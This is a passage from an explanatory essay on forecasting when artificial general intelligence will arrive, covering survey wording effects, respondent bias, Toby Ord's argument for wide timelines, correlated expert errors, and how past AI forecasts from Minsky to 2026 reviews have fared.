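A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For the task question, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the change in opinion between 2022 and 2023, but even the later answer of 34 years was sooner than the combined answer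 of 37 years in 2022, so surveys like these are better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving a date.

LEAP's question has a different problem, because it asks people to predict what the panel will say. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most of the panel won't recognize it until 2045 should answer 2045. The institute had a sensible reason for the design, since a panel vote gives the question a definite outcome. LEAP's definition also requires AI to succeed in *every* desk occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years after most office work had changed.

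Details of wording also get lost when people repeat the results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting and that the team checked the text. One chapter still describes the 2023 task question as being about machines that can do "most" professions as well as a typical human, a definition from an older survey. The summary says the occupation question requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Mistakes like these make the 69-year gap look easier to explain than it is.

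### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Most groups they compared responded at similar rates, which suggests that traits like career stage or location didn't skew the sample much. It is harder to check whether people with strong opinions about AGI were more likely to reply.

Some surveys clearly drew on enthusiasts. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a well-known one in 2012 and 2013, and 72 of its 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that this group was also the most willing to respond, and that only 29 respondents came from a list of the field's most-cited authors. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Those at the conference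 on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were less uncertain.

Comparing two groups that forecast the same threshold gives an idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put even odds on machines doing every task by 2047. Epoch AI reports that half of the people who volunteered to forecast AI's progress in 2025 expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Many of these volunteers were junior AI professionals who worried about catastrophic outcomes. They were also surveyed after the researchers, which may explain part of the 17-year gap.

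People who expect AGI soon have more reason to attend a conference about it, but people who study a question closely may also know more about it, so enthusiasm alone is not a good reason to dismiss a forecast as biased. A survey's average depends on whom it asked, but that doesn't tell us which group is right. Forecasts also differ by where researchers studied. In 2023, those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median 11 years earlier than the rest.

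Money could also distort forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI attract investment partly because they are too vague and distant to check now. Many corporate statements fit that description, but some give dates that can be checked. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030.

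An incentive to say something makes the statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. If a chief executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, a listener should keep their previous estimate rather than move it later. Todd found in October 2026 that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, so their forecasts seem to contain some information despite the incentive. Most researchers in the surveys have less at stake, though many work for AI companies or depend on interest in the field for funding.

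### Ord's case for broad timelines

In an essay published by Forethought in 2026, Toby Ord argues that people should respond to this disagreement with a wide probability distribution. He thinks most people should not pick a side between short and long timelines, as they usually do. First, very capable people who have studied the question disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must assume that those who disagree with them are unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but between equals the other person sees more clearly half the time. Second, many of these capable people hold wide distributions themselves.

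Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people often cite as the leading advocate of short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution, which is for transformative AI, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

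Ord also thinks that much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Some emphasize what would matter most and say that the world could change completely within a few years, while others emphasize what is most probable and say that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution.

The two sources of width add up in a simple way. If every forecaster in a group gets equal weight, then

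total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. If so, the combined distribution has about twice the variance of a typical panelist's and a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

The three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue about remote jobs gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. As an illustration, we can assign each a made-up 80% interval from 0.3 to 3.3 times their median. On a logarithmic scale, this makes each forecaster's own uncertainty equal to the variation between forecasters.

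| Forecast | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1.2 years | 4 years | 13 years |
| Second forecaster | 4 years | 13 years | 43 years |
| Third forecaster | 12 years | 40 years | 133 years |
| All three, equally weighted | 2 years | 13 years | 72 years |

Someone who trusts all three forecasters equally ends up with the second forecaster's median but a much wider range. Accounting for the disagreement raises the probability they assign to both a very early and a very late arrival.

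Kokotajlo's figures are already out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August its 80% interval was only about three years wide, and by late November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. We should expect a narrower range for an easier target, but Ord can no longer use Kokotajlo so easily to show that even people with short timelines are very uncertain. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil still supports the other half of his argument.

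### When should new evidence narrow the range?

Ord expects people to respond to evidence, so he doesn't claim that disagreement alone justifies a wide range. If it did, a forecaster could never narrow the range until everyone agreed, and some people may still dispute whether AGI exists after it arrives. The remaining question is how evidence can narrow the range while experts still disagree.

New evidence can narrow the combined forecast when the forecasters had expected different things. Suppose the trial of AI in randomly chosen office jobs takes place next year and AI matches the new recruits. Before the trial, the first forecaster in the table had given this result a 60% chance, the second 20% and the third 5%. Someone who had trusted all three equally should now weight them at about 71%, 24% and 6%. The combined median falls from 13 years to under 6, and the 80% interval shrinks from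 2–72 years to about 1.5–28, even if the third forecaster concedes nothing. If all three had given the result the same chance, the weights would not change, however spectacular the result was.

This method only works if forecasters say in advance what they expect, and they often don't. The change in Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2026 is an example. Most of the reasons that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave were measurements: METR had revised its tests, new models had done well, and the doubling time looked closer to 4 months than to 5.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That was a judgement, so another forecaster could accept every measurement, keep the three-year requirement and change their forecast much less.

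People who answered a survey in 2023 hadn't seen the mathematics results or time horizons of 2026. Their answers differ from current forecasts partly for that reason, so the difference doesn't show that informed people disagree today. Treating it as current disagreement would make the range of estimates too wide and too late. Forecasters who have different thresholds in mind can also give different dates without disagreeing.

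Some disagreement remains after these corrections. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how long AI research could keep speeding itself up. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They also mention a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks from AI for months, yet their views hardly converged. Ord's argument applies best to disagreements like these, where more discussion of the existing evidence doesn't seem to help.

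A very wide range also has a drawback, because it is hard to prove wrong. Ord's interval would contain almost any date from 2029 to the 2120s. But using his argument to avoid ever being wrong would be a misunderstanding, since his forecast does make some testable claims, such as a 10% chance that transformative AI comes within three years. If it did come by then, a forecaster who had given 50% would have done better, having assigned five times as much probability to what happened.

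### How many independent opinions?

Averaging many forecasts works well when their errors are independent, because forecasts that are too early cancel those that are too late. AI experts read the same papers, look at the same charts and talk to each other, so many of their errors are probably in the same direction.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of opinions. If n people's errors are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

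n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.05, they would be worth about 20 independent opinions. At 0.2 they would be worth five, and at 0.5 just two. Nobody can measure the true correlation before AGI arrives, but even a low one makes most of the sample redundant.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than the size of a survey suggests. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction sites and computing models, which they call independent methods. These methods aren't fully independent, since people on Metaculus read the models and the surveys, and ChatGPT impressed survey respondents, forecasters and modellers at the same time. The shift may still be justified, because one good piece of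 evidence can change many minds. But that evidence shouldn't be counted again for each method it influenced.

Shared errors are also a reason to consider dates outside the range of published forecasts. If all forecasters rely on the same chart and it measures the wrong thing, the true date could lie outside all their intervals, and averaging the forecasts wouldn't reveal this. So the lack of independence mostly supports Ord's conclusion. It also means that people shouldn't simply adopt the result of a poll. An analyst with good evidence that few others have considered adds more to the collective estimate by reporting that evidence than by quietly moving to the average.

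Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 44% of respondents thought their own view of the date differed "not much" from that of a typical AI researcher, and only 10% thought it differed a lot. Individual forecasts varied so widely that many of the 44% must have been wrong. Researchers who wrongly believe that their colleagues agree with them have one less reason to doubt their own estimates.

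### Declining to give a number

*Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls all AGI forecasts "completely unrigorous and worthy of extreme skepticism". It cites surveys of AI researchers to show people who trust forecasts how much opinion varies, without claiming that the surveys are right.

Refusing to give a probability looks more modest than giving one, and sometimes it is. A figure such as 37% looks like a measurement but may be only a hunch, and listeners tend to forget the caveats. It is also good practice to decline to say when AGI will arrive until someone has said what would count as AGI. The large wording effects also support the sceptics, since a well-informed opinion shouldn't depend so much on whether a survey uses the word "tasks" or "occupations".

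Refusing to give a probability of AGI becomes less modest once a decision depends on that probability. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years, but would be useless otherwise. On expected cost alone, the preparations are worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that time is above 2%. An adviser who won't give a probability but recommends doing nothing is in effect claiming, without defending it, that the chance is lower. That is a stronger claim than most forecasters make. An adviser who recommended spending the whole national budget on preparations would be making an equally strong claim in the other direction.

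A better way to be modest is to give a range of probabilities, such as a 5% to 60% chance within ten years, and say that the evidence doesn't allow anything more exact. In the example, the whole range is above the 2% threshold, so the government should prepare whichever figure is right. If the preparations cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%, which falls inside the range, and the decision would depend on whether the true probability is above 20%, which nobody knows. The 28% of Gates's interviewees who gave very wide ranges were closer to this approach than those who named a decade or those who said never.

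### Acting on a wide range

A wide range of forecasts doesn't justify waiting for certainty, because the uncertainty will probably last until shortly before AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aircraft that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody would wait for the experts to agree before refusing to board. The analogy supports the point but makes the choice look too easy. A passenger can take another flight, whereas preparing for AGI diverts money and people from other work, and no one can opt out of AI entirely.

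Besides hedging against an early arrival, Ord wants people who already work on the risks of AI to take slow projects more seriously. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of the book coming too late removes only about a fifth of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time, even after allowing for early arrival. One could reply that work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while slow projects are worth nothing if it comes early. This is a reason to favour urgent work, but not to abandon slow projects.

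Plans for later dates should also allow for change. Ord points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, the American government and the technology itself may all be different. Proposals that depend on today's politicians or models are most useful if AI of this kind comes soon.

RAND's review gives advice that is more specific to governments and doesn't depend on the survey details it gets wrong. Sarma and colleagues suggest linking each kind of policy to the relevant evidence. Governments should base security measures on when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, even if nobody can buy the system yet, and plan them around the shorter of the plausible timelines. Retraining and unemployment support can follow actual job losses and wage changes, but governments have to build the systems that deliver them years ahead. Investing in technical expertise and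 AI testing makes sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. They also warn that preparing too eagerly has downsides that are easy to overlook, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

They want governments to decide in advance what would make them stop assuming that AGI is far off. One trigger they suggest is AI carrying out more than half of AI research, which is hard for outsiders to check while the companies redact their evidence. Another is AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. Demonstrations from 2026, in which AI finished easily checked software tasks that would take people months, have arguably already met this second trigger.

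## How past forecasts of AI turned out

One way to choose between forecasters who disagree is to see how earlier forecasts turned out. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Forecasts from the 1960s mostly promised too much, and AI forecasts still have that reputation, but in the last few years most forecasters have underestimated progress.

### What Minsky did and didn't predict

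The best-known failed forecast is Marvin Minsky's. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky said it would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Darrach, other researchers thought Minsky was a little too optimistic and said it would take 15 years.

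Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Nobody can now establish what Minsky said, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

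In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first guess.

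Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 59% who expected it within 50 years were too early, but the rest may have been right. Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The claim that experts have promised AGI within 20 years in every decade is therefore an exaggeration.

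### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace such anecdotes with a count. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions from literature published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, where given, the year by which a forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI.

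The midpoint rule made the predictions comparable but could also distort them. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet the rule could assign them dates fifty years apart.

Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. They thought this was to be expected, because people develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and those who predict AGI decades ahead must wait decades to find out. The theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying also failed their test, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

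The finding about experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction, which included "expert authority" as an option. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

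Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people making them worked on. AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 predictions (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). The last column below uses the cleaned data and comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
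|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although the last two medians each come from only six people. The difference doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, because most of the dates they predicted are still in the future.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others, and inferred that newer ones probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Because short predictions fail first, half of those six are ten-year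 predictions, compared with a third of all nine.

The same bias affects popular accounts of past AI forecasts. Predictions of AGI by 2000 have already failed, but a prediction of 2100 can't fail yet unless AGI arrives early, so a list of famous failures will consist almost entirely of forecasts that were too optimistic. People with striking views are also more likely to announce them, and AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

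### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there still weren't enough. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are a weaker test of his claim about ability, since a system could read scans better than a radiologist and still leave much of the job undone.

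Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was closer. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. By September, AI was not writing 90% of code. In July 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, by the company's account. So even a company that builds these systems was below 90% about sixteen months after the forecast. That error is small for planning the next decade but was large for deciding whether to hire programmers in 2025.

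Only one of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true. The site looks for the loudest predictions, so this isn't a typical success rate. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten forecasts a year and grades them the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. It is hard to learn much from either rate without knowing how bold the forecasts were, because anyone could score 100% by predicting every year that AI will improve.

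### A gold medal at 2.3%

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer questions about threats to humanity, and some of the questions concerned how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
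|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 2.3% chance comes up about once in 43 tries, so the gold medal alone could have been bad luck. The four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the specialists' about 1 in 500, which would favour the specialists' view by 65 to 1. The medal alone favours it by less than 4 to 1.

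On climate technology, the superforecasters' more cautious forecast was closer to the result. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the specialists. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

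### Todd's scores for the last 18 months

In an October 2026 review, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened since early 2025. Some of his figures come from the LEAP expert panel, which he joined as a forecaster in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
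| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
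| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off, since what they predicted would happen in six months usually happened in six to 18. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, although it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion a year, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

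The largest error was in mathematics. The researchers' date of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, and AI got there 28 years earlier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this kind of progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

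Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

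Todd is scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he might be inclined to find that sceptics did badly. But he also reports his own errors, with three of his five formal forecasts falling within his stated range and two proving much too slow. A bigger problem is that he scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. Before the deadline, a forecast can be shown to be too low but not too high. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year might still turn out to be too high.

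The ten forecasts that Ajeya Cotra scored five months early in Planned Obsolescence have the same difficulty. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, which could be proved wrong in the summer but not confirmed until the year was over. Cotra first decided that this forecast had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Early scoring can't explain an error of 28 years, but it makes a set of forecasts seem to underestimate AI progress more than it will at the deadline.

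Other groups also did better than Todd's "almost everyone" suggests. Epoch AI found that volunteers forecasting AI's progress in 2025 gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, close to the actual result of 40.7%. They underestimated the results by more on simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on the hacking test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the first large survey of AI researchers, from 2016, and judged them "just right" overall.

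### From tests to AGI

People who forecast benchmarks well may not forecast AGI well. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. Bostrom's answer will test forecasts for only one date and under one person's definition, but no question settled so far has come as close to testing a forecast of AGI itself.

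The direction of the errors also depends on what people are forecasting. Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. This record suggests that predicted dates for AGI will be too late if AGI is defined by high benchmark scores, but they could just as easily be too early if it is defined by replacing workers.

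### Should forecasters have seen the revisions coming?

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It uses Metaculus to show how often AI has surprised forecasters. Between 2021 and 2023, the site's estimated date for the first general AI moved 16 years earlier. The last row adds the estimate from February 2026.

| Year of estimate | Median date | Years away |
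|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters should have moved further the first time, because a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance and thinks there is a 75% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 40%. Their estimate must then fall to zero in the remaining 25% of cases, since 75% of 40% is already 30%. If they can't imagine evidence that would rule out AGI by 2040, their 30% estimate is too low today.

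So a forecaster can reasonably think a small rise is likely only if a large fall is also possible. A run of rises doesn't prove a mistake, because the large fall may not have happened. Two moves in the same direction are even weaker evidence, since half of all pairs would match if each move were equally likely to go up or down.

The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, and median dates behave differently. If AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 20 years away, so the median date moves one year later every year. The forecast people joke about, that AGI is always 20 years away, can therefore be reasonable. Metaculus forecasters who still had a median date of 2033 in 2026 had not ignored three years of news, because without encouraging progress they should probably have moved to a later date.

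Extrapolating from past revisions would have worked badly. Someone who expected the Metaculus date to keep moving four years earlier each year would have predicted that by early 2026 it would be before 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* shows that the median of one forecaster behind *AI 2027* went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Experts' timelines began to shorten again just as Wiblin finished explaining why so many had lengthened. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they needed another decade of work. Two months later, new agents made him feel further behind as a programmer than ever.

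Still, some of the surprise was avoidable. Todd could have found his mistake about the scale of test scores without any new evidence, and anyone whose benchmark forecasts keep coming out too low should raise the next ones. Whether to also move the date for AGI depends on why the forecasts were too low. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master a certain test in ten years and reach AGI ten years after that, but AI masters the test in five. If research is going twice as fast as expected, AGI is now five years away. If the test was just easier than it looked, AGI is still 15 years away, as originally forecast.
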